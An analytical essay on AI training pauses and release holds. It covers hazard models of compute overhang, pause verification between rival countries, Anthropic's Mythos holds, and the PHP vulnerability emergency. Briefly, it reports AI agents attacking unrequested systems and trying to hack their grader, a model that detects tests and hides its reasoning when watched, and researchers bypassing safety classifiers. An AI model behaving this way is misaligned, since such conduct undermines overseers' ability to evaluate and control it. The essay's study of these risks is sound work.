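Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* draws a distinction between two kinds of danger that helps show whether a fast catch-up is worse than steady progress. *State hazard* builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is added with each advance to a more capable model, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave.

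The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two risks to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Each day in the thin air near the summit adds some danger, and so does each stretch of rock, where the climber could fall. A slower climber spends more days in thin air but crosses the same amount of rock.

In symbols, if h is the state hazard per month at some level of capability and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, then

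hazard rate = h + k × speed

Over the whole climb, state hazard adds up to h times the months spent at each level. Step hazard adds up to k times the distance climbed, whatever the speed. A pause postpones step hazard, because the laboratory still has to take the same steps later. State hazard continues during the pause.

Gan shows that if compute keeps growing, a pause is not a pure loss even when nobody learns anything from it. On the account above, such a pause looks like a pure loss because it adds months of state hazard and prevents no steps.

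### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan's scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability over the 18 months is 75 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. Compute doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. The models also speed up research as they improve, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

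Now suppose the laboratory stops all capability research for 12 months at the very start, and suppose (to isolate the effect of time) that safety research achieves nothing, during the pause or afterwards. The change in cumulative hazard is

exposure while waiting - exposure saved afterwards

The first term is small. The early model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so 12 months of waiting add 0.028.

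The second term comes from the overhang. When research resumes, the laboratory has four times the compute it had at the start and works twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause. This advantage shrinks to about 35 percent by the end of the climb. The whole climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months. The second half, where the models are most dangerous, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Spending less time with dangerous models reduces the state hazard, by 0.201 over the whole climb.

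Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. This pause helps only because of the overhang, which critics of a pause feared. Without the overhang, the laboratory would resume at its old speed after a year and end up with 0.028 more cumulative hazard than if it had never stopped.

The result depends heavily on when the pause begins. The table applies Gan's formula to 12-month pauses with different starting dates.

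| Pause begins (month) | Exposure added while waiting | Exposure saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | -4.7 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | -3.6 |
| 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 |

The saving barely changes, but the cost of waiting grows about twentyfold, because a later pause means spending a year with a much more dangerous model. Any pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. This is awkward for policy, since governments are more likely to call a halt once the models have become alarming. (The conclusion would be different if researchers learned a lot during the pause.)

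Slowing down can also be worse than stopping. If a rule cut the share of compute used for capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent, moving through the capability levels would take 30 months instead of 18. If safety research were useless, this would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The slower laboratory spends extra time at every level, including the last and most dangerous ones, whereas an early pause adds all the extra time while capabilities are still low.

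### When catching up is itself dangerous

The calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that ten steps are equally dangerous whether a laboratory takes them in ten months or five. This may understate the danger of moving faster, because a laboratory in a hurry has less time to test each model before it builds the next, and outsiders have less time to notice problems. The Forest Service's reviewers suspected that crews catching up on delayed burns took more risks, and AI researchers would presumably respond to similar pressure in the same way.

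In an invented example, a laboratory has ten steps left and normally takes one a month. State hazard is 0.01 a month, and each step at normal speed adds 0.02. If the laboratory first pauses for four months, state hazard during the pause is only 0.002 a month because its model is still an early one. Extra chips then let it take the ten steps in eight months.

| | No pause | Pause, step hazard in proportion to speed | Pause, step hazard with the square of speed |
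|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| State hazard during the steps | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Step hazard | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.338 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 26% | 25% | 29% |

In the last column, where monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed, a laboratory going 25 percent faster faces 56 percent more step hazard each month. It faces this for eight months instead of ten, so total step hazard rises by a quarter. That increase outweighs the small saving in state hazard, so the pause does harm. In this example the pause breaks even if step hazard grows with speed to the power of about 1.26, and it does harm at any higher power.

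Gan says the overhang worry would be right under this condition, but does not calculate it. Using the square in Gan's scenario, while keeping the step hazard at full speed unchanged, adds about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard of the 12-month early pause. The pause then raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70. The pause breaks even at a power of about 1.65. Nobody has measured the true power for AI or has an obvious way to do so, which leaves the central claim of the overhang argument open.

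The other inputs are also judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is more worried than most. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction. If the starting risk were 10 percent and every hazard were scaled down equally, the early pause would lower the risk to about 8.8 percent.

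The even split between state and step hazard is a guess too. If all the danger came from steps and stayed proportional to speed, a pause would make no difference. If state hazard were the same for weak and strong models, a pause would always add risk, because reaching the final model would take longer. The pause lowers risk only because Gan assumes that the final model is some 250 times as dangerous per month as the first.

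If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, the benefit of an early pause drops to 2.3 points. Compute in the model also grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but companies forbidden to train would probably buy fewer chips. That would shrink the overhang, which would reduce both the saving and the danger of a rush.

### Whether standing still is safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that economists have too often assumed the world is safe during a pause, which makes pausing look better. If any risky technology already exists, further progress can lower risk by producing protective technology sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is therefore typically above zero and may be high.

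In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) gave a reason similar to Gan's, that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. But in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that faster growth raises the risk of the transition if the hazard grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The best growth rate may then be limited, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

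This is a good argument against stopping all technology for ever. It applies less to a training pause, because the 2024 result concerns an acceleration of every sector at once. A training pause would hold back one sector, which may be unusually dangerous, while medicine and most other protective technology kept improving. But some of that technology would come later without stronger AI, and people disagree about how much later.

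Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the danger of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, launching it now gives a longer expected life for any x below about 97 percent, because (1 - x) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

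This hazard stays roughly constant during a pause, rather than building up as fuel does, and about as many people die in each year of waiting as in the last. The argument also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, and his own 2003 paper found that, from their point of view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Someone who cares about both groups will favor a position between the two. The 1,400-year figure is also speculative, although a much smaller gain would still justify some risk.

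Bostrom favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. But he also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Because of overhang, progress after a pause could come in a burst that is riskier than steady progress would have been. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on a home computer and no government can control it. He gives no probabilities, so the list is more useful as warnings for whoever designs a pause than as an argument against pausing.

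He also expects the side effects to depend on who pauses. A leading company can pause without a new regulator by using up part of its lead, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban can last longer and go wrong in more ways. A worldwide ban leaves the fewest places for the work to move to but is the most likely to become permanent.

### An agreement between rivals

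Two countries could agree to pause together so that neither falls behind. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China make such a deal and pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its chips and admit inspectors. One side could still cheat, and Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how this danger changes during the pause.

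In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. At first, it makes 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods and the rest through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

Now both countries pause, and the gap between their best models stays the same, so an observer who compared only those models would see no change. But the follower's stock of chips keeps growing, so the later it starts cheating, the faster its secret research will go. After one year of the pause it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond.

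This is the clearest case of hazards building up during any kind of AI pause. It resembles the tank at Visakhapatnam, where the thermometer showed a steady temperature while the inhibitor ran out.

Gan assigns made-up values to the possible outcomes to find out how long an agreement can last. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts and they race. Once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent, a country can no longer expect to gain by cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

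If the follower needs 12 months, inspectors have 12 months to reach that 32 percent. If it needs 5.7 months, they have to inspect about twice as intensively, which costs about twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for inspections.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left over |
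|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | -0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the follower needs about 6.9 months to catch up. Plan A calls for 60 months.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last at least until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. The date falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months instead of six. Countries that are more alike have less time still. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, so the two could not reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

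The example's values are invented, and its assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss is especially questionable. In the same model, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is worth a lot by itself, for example as a military advantage.

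The threat to restart may also not be credible. By the model's estimates, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a leader who believed this estimate would rather let the other side cheat than join the race. If these risks replace the milder invented ones, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research has made a race more survivable.

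The shrinking of the response time is much more certain than any of these dates because it follows from the growth of compute. The response time would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze each side's stock of chips and someone could verify the freeze. An agreement that stops training but not chip production therefore needs inspections that get stricter every year, or an end date set before the response time becomes too short.

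### When only one country slows down

When a country restricts its own laboratories, its rival keeps going. In Gan's model, two kinds of domestic limits make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which forces laboratories to slow down whenever they reach it. The other is a lag, which restricts researchers to using models that are some months old when they develop new ones.

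| Rule in the leading country | Leader's own probability of catastrophe, ignoring the rival | Global probability with the rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow the leader mostly in the late stages of capability growth. The rival, which does less safety research, catches up just as the models become most dangerous, so for a while there are two dangerous programmes instead of one. This is what Graham and Wiener call a risk offset, because the same danger to the same people now comes from another source. In the model, spreading the delay over the whole period of capability growth works better. Holding capability research to a constant 2.5 percent of compute lowers the global figure to 57 percent, and a limit of 5 percent combined with a 25 percent share for safety research lowers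 it to 41 percent. A plain 12-month pause, with all of the leader's compute serving customers, lowers the global figure to 71 percent but lets the rival overtake.

These comparisons assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it is finished, the global probability is 99 percent with no rule or with the ceiling, and 97 percent with the lag, so the two rules no longer do harm. The choice of rule still matters, because the 5 percent limit with 25 percent for safety research lowers the probability to 86 percent. The results for the ceiling and the lag give a reason to test domestic rules against a rival that keeps going, but they do not show that a risk ceiling would backfire in reality.

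### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has tried a small pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

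Anthropic is still doing research on a smaller scale, so it can keep improving its methods. The delay does not apply to its competitors. As a separate experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of its length. The figure is a forecast from a model, but it is easy to believe. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start, which is much more than Anthropic has stopped, would reach the final level only about 15 days late because it would come back with more compute.

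A six-week overhang is presumably too small to cause a dangerous rush, and a postponement of two or three days is too short for the rest of the world to make good use of it. The delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic fixes something in those weeks that it would not have fixed while pretraining went ahead. Outsiders can't judge that until the company describes what it changed.

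## Holding back the release of finished AI models

A company can also finish training a model and then keep it from the public. A pause on release differs from a pause on training because the model already exists, so its developer can still use it and a thief could steal it. Everyone else, including criminals and the people who defend against them, has to wait for access.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model can help programmers fix their code or criminals break into it. Holding it back makes the world safer only if the delay hinders criminals more than programmers.

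### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company promised them up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At that point 99 percent of them were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

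By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed, but it gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
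| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked, because the maintainers asked it to.)

Anthropic said it was withholding the model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* adds that Anthropic was short of compute. If so, the company could not have served everyone in April even if it had released the model, so the hold deprived the public of less than it seems.

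On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but adds *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If someone asks for help with hacking, or with most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that some of the redirected requests were harmless.

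The company released the model in June because, it said, the classifiers had become robust enough. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had such safeguards. The company had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch, and testers in an external contest had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the filters for a wide range of dangerous tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An outsider cannot tell whether the filters became strong enough that week or the company accepted more risk.

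The public therefore waited nine weeks for a filtered version, and most people still cannot use the unfiltered one. When Anthropic updated both models in September, it again limited Mythos to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and any security team can apply.

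### The government's stop in June and the hold in November

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut down both new models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not specify the security concern.

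The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

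This account comes from the company, which wanted its product back in use. If the account is accurate, the order reduced the danger very little and took Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defence. Losing access probably did little harm, though. The order didn't cover older models, so the partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, and some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks.

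The complaint that the government blocks releases on unstated criteria seems to rest mainly on this episode. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law provided for such an approval, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that it had no set process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear rules. Such rules could also exempt defenders, which is hard to arrange at short notice when an order arrives.

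On 30 November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, it also announced a hold on releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the hold covers new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some of them. The hold is to last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. This condition is better than a fixed date if the standard is public and measurable. Otherwise the hold could drag on, as Kano's polio boycott did, or end as soon as a competitor launches something.

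Companies also hold models back because of what the models themselves might do. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Giving defenders early access does not address this risk well, because the model could misbehave on their computers too.

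### Flaws that stay unfixed

The most direct argument against a hold is that defenders need the model. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time of the April announcement. An organisation without access would presumably have missed most of them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the best available tools, but by June it had given about 200 organisations access.

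Unlike a ban on chimney sweeping, which lets new tar build up, holding back an AI model does not create new software flaws. The flaw in OpenBSD dated from the 1990s. Flaws accumulate only as people write new code, and each one is dangerous only if somebody finds it. A hold also keeps the model from attackers, so the old flaws stay about as hard to find as before. The danger rises sharply when attackers get a similarly capable model, and it then depends on how many flaws remain.

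Wider access would also have helped less than the Firefox figures suggest, because people could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 14 percent of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The company expected many more fixes soon, since most of the reports were recent, but several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. If thousands more people had scanned the same projects, they would mostly have sent more reports to the same few volunteers.

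Businesses that repair their own code can fix flaws quickly. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Holding back Mythos therefore probably harmed well-staffed companies outside the programme the most, because they could have acted on its results at once, and small volunteer projects the least.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

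About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP project noticed signs of a serious flaw in the language. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. The organisation behind PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

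On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security company, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server. The researcher had worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, through a programme for vetted security experts. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and a third company found another way to exploit it within two weeks. The PHP team made the repair its top priority. It used Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool to check reports, though people made every decision, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

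The repair took ten weeks. The team planned to publish it, together with a fix for a second critical flaw, at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, and sent it in advance to companies that distribute PHP so that everyone could update at once. The secret came out two days early:

- At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. One consultant who had posted them apologised later, saying that a contact had told them there was no embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*).
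- At 19:30 the team moved the release forward by a day.
- At about 20:00 Calif published a video of its demonstration attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix early, published it more than six hours before the new release time. Attackers could now study the repair while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's co-founder, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted other researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not just to customers.

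By then people were already scanning for vulnerable websites. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaw appeared in its traffic at 03:59 that morning, ten hours before the official release. However, senders labelled about a third of the traffic it recorded over the next day or so as defensive.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not install the fix to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took their sites down as a precaution. Australia's cyber security agency also took down its site, which carried its advice on the flaw. Many owners could not simply update, because 73 percent of PHP installations were running old versions that no longer received regular fixes.

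The attackers had less success than people feared. Their first confirmed successes were against decoy servers that researcher Adel Karimi had set up to attract them (Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Some experts concluded that the threat had been overblown.

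Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* offers another explanation. The security company asked five models to adapt a working attack to a new target in an isolated test. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but three open models, which anyone can download and run unmonitored, failed. Each real target needs its own adaptation, so attackers without a frontier model need a lot of skill. Hacktron also points out that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that hackers risk prison. One test of five models cannot separate these causes, but it is some evidence that restricting the strongest models slowed attackers.

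The PHP case is fairly good evidence for giving defenders access first. People had known of the problem for two years without fixing it, and an AI-assisted demonstration made it urgent. If the same models had been open to everyone without filters in August, criminals could have used them to look for the flaw during the ten weeks of repair. Two groups reported it on the same day, which suggests it was not hard to find with the right tools.

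The case also shows how easily a head start can be lost. A fix for so much of the internet has to involve many people, and one misinformed contact can reveal it. Even without a leak, attackers can learn where the flaw was from the published repair, so the danger peaks just after publication, while millions of sites remain unrepaired. Somebody may also have known about the flaw before the leak, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoys on 17 October, three days earlier, according to *php2shell PHP Flaw*.

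### The gap between internal and public models

During a hold on release, a developer can keep using the new model and build a stronger one with it. The public sees only the older models and may face a larger jump in capability when the hold ends. Schools, employers and regulators would then have to adapt to several steps of progress at once. Critics of a training pause expect a similar jump from a compute overhang, but during a release hold the developer has already taken the intermediate steps in private.

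The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends the reverse order. Among other measures, it proposes a lag like the one Gan modelled, which would keep each new model out of AI research for perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get each model before it helped to build the next, which the group thinks would help society respond. Anthropic's own 14-day wait before using a new model in such research is much too short to have this effect during an open-ended hold on release.

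There is little evidence that the first Mythos hold left the public unprepared. Anthropic announced what the model could do on the day it announced the hold, and published figures on its discoveries six weeks later. People could therefore start preparing without access to the model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release. Anthropic also kept selling other models, which improved in the meantime, so Fable 5 was a smaller jump for its customers than it would otherwise have been.

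Reading about a model is still a poor substitute for using it. A hospital can prepare for more cyberattacks after reading a press release, but it is unlikely to discover how its own staff would misuse or over-trust the new model. A nine-week gap probably matters little, but a year-long hold would matter much more, especially if the company said nothing about what it was using. The November hold may widen the gap less than it appears to, because Amodei described costly delays to internal launches as well as commercial ones.

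### Rivals and the expiry date

Holding back a model works only while nobody else offers the same ability without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates China's lag at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models.

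That last estimate concerns a halt to development, but part of the reasoning also applies to release. Competitors can train their own models on a public model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Withholding a model denies them those answers, so they may take slightly longer to catch up and the hold may stay useful for longer. Fable 5's classifiers also look for attempts at distillation.

The PHP case suggests that Anthropic's forecast was about right for its closest rival. By August, four months after the Mythos announcement, an OpenAI model was helping to find flaws of the same kind. But OpenAI also restricted and monitored that use, so how long holding back a model helps depends on when the least careful capable developer releases one. As of late October, the three open models in Hacktron's test had not caught up.

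Holding back a finished model is worthwhile if defenders use the temporary head start it gives them. But because the head start won't last, a company gains little by holding a model back after rivals have released equally capable ones, and defenders should deal first with the flaws that weaker models will soon be able to find.

### Three ways to release a dangerous model

An invented example can compare a blanket hold, access for defenders first, and release to everyone at once. Suppose important software contains 1,000 serious flaws. While attackers lack the model, each flaw leads to 0.0001 successful attacks a month. Once they have it, the rate is ten times as high. A careless rival will give attackers the model after nine months, whatever the company does.

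Without the model, repairs only keep pace with new flaws. If selected defenders have it, they remove 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, and the rate rises to 15 percent if everyone has it. The table shows the number of attacks expected before the flaws are gone.

| Policy | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Attacks before | Attacks after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket hold for nine months | 1,000 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
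| Defenders first for nine months | 387 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Everyone at once | 1,000 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The blanket hold does worst because it delays the race between repair and attack by nine months while ordinary attacks continue. Giving defenders access first more than halves the total, but the benefit depends on how quickly they can make repairs. If overworked maintainers remove only 2 percent of the flaws a month, the total rises to 6.4, and below about 1.5 percent, releasing the model to everyone at once would be better.

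A blanket hold looks better if the company uses the time to build filters. If every developer adopts the filters and they halve the rate of attacks after release, the blanket hold leads to 4.2 attacks, compared with 1.9 when defenders get early access. Anthropic combined early access with filters, which was probably the best available choice. The filters help much less if a rival releases a similar model without them.

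The example treats all defenders alike, but somebody has to choose which ones get access. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which could already afford good security. A small software firm had to wait for the partners to find and repair flaws in products it relied on, and got no help with its own code beyond what public models offered. Admitting more organisations would be fairer and speed up repairs, but each new member is another possible source of leaks or misuse. The October programme deals with this by offering different levels of access, which seems sensible as long as the vetting is quick.

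### What would show that a hold had raised risk

Anthropic's figures cover flaws found and fixed, but not the attacks that those fixes prevented or that the hold allowed. For a better test, investigators could take break-ins that happened during a hold and run the withheld model on the software involved to see whether it finds the flaw the attackers used. If it often does, and the victims had asked for access and had the staff to fix the flaws, the hold probably caused some of the harm.

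Anthropic could also compare organisations that it narrowly accepted into its programme with those it narrowly rejected. If the rejected ones suffered more break-ins over the following year, that would be strong evidence that the hold harmed them, though Anthropic would have to weigh that harm against the attacks that a wider release would have made possible. Evidence that criminals had an equally good model during the hold would count more heavily against the policy, because the hold would then have delayed only defenders.

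Testing the claim about the public gap would instead mean comparing the damage in the months after a long hold ends with the damage after releases made in smaller steps. Any of these counts would take time. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that earlier break-ins through the PHP flaws may still come to light.

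## Whether safety research should continue during an AI pause

People who want an AI pause mostly want it to give safety researchers time to catch up. These researchers work on alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour. They use the same chips as the people who make models stronger, and often the same methods. A pause on all AI research would therefore stop their work too.

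Some pauses could end only if safety research continued. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on how far developers may push their models. Developers would stay within the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. They could not reach that milestone if work on monitoring stopped too.

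Even a pause that lets safety research continue can waste time, because researchers would have only existing models to study, and these may not teach them much about stronger ones.

### What existing models can teach

Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023, partly because she expected it to stall alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They worked on theory and toy problems, and Belrose thought little of that work had proved useful. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which in her view developers could already align fairly well. She expected plausible but false ideas to take hold because no experiment would expose them.

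The usual reply is that existing models would remain available during a pause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that researchers could keep studying today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones. How much they would learn depends on how capable today's models are.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, more or less agrees with Belrose about 2023. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would also spend the time on interpretability and testing, according to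 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

One of Amodei's reasons for slowing AI development is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Researchers can now study such behaviour in models too weak to do catastrophic damage with it. Amodei opposes a pause and only wants to slow development, but his point about research also applies to a pause.

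It is less clear whether lessons from one model hold for the next, and OpenAI's experience with its model Astra is discouraging. Testers rely heavily on a model's behavior in tests and on its *chain of thought*, a written log of its reasoning. According to Rodriguez, Astra identified about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

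This is only one case, and it concerns checking a model rather than making it safe. But it fits Belrose's argument, because people learned how badly the checks worked on a stronger model only by trying them on one. It also fits Amodei's argument, because Astra now exists and a pause would give researchers time to find better checks before anyone trains its successor.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

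Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop stronger ones, so that people have time to examine it first. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains.

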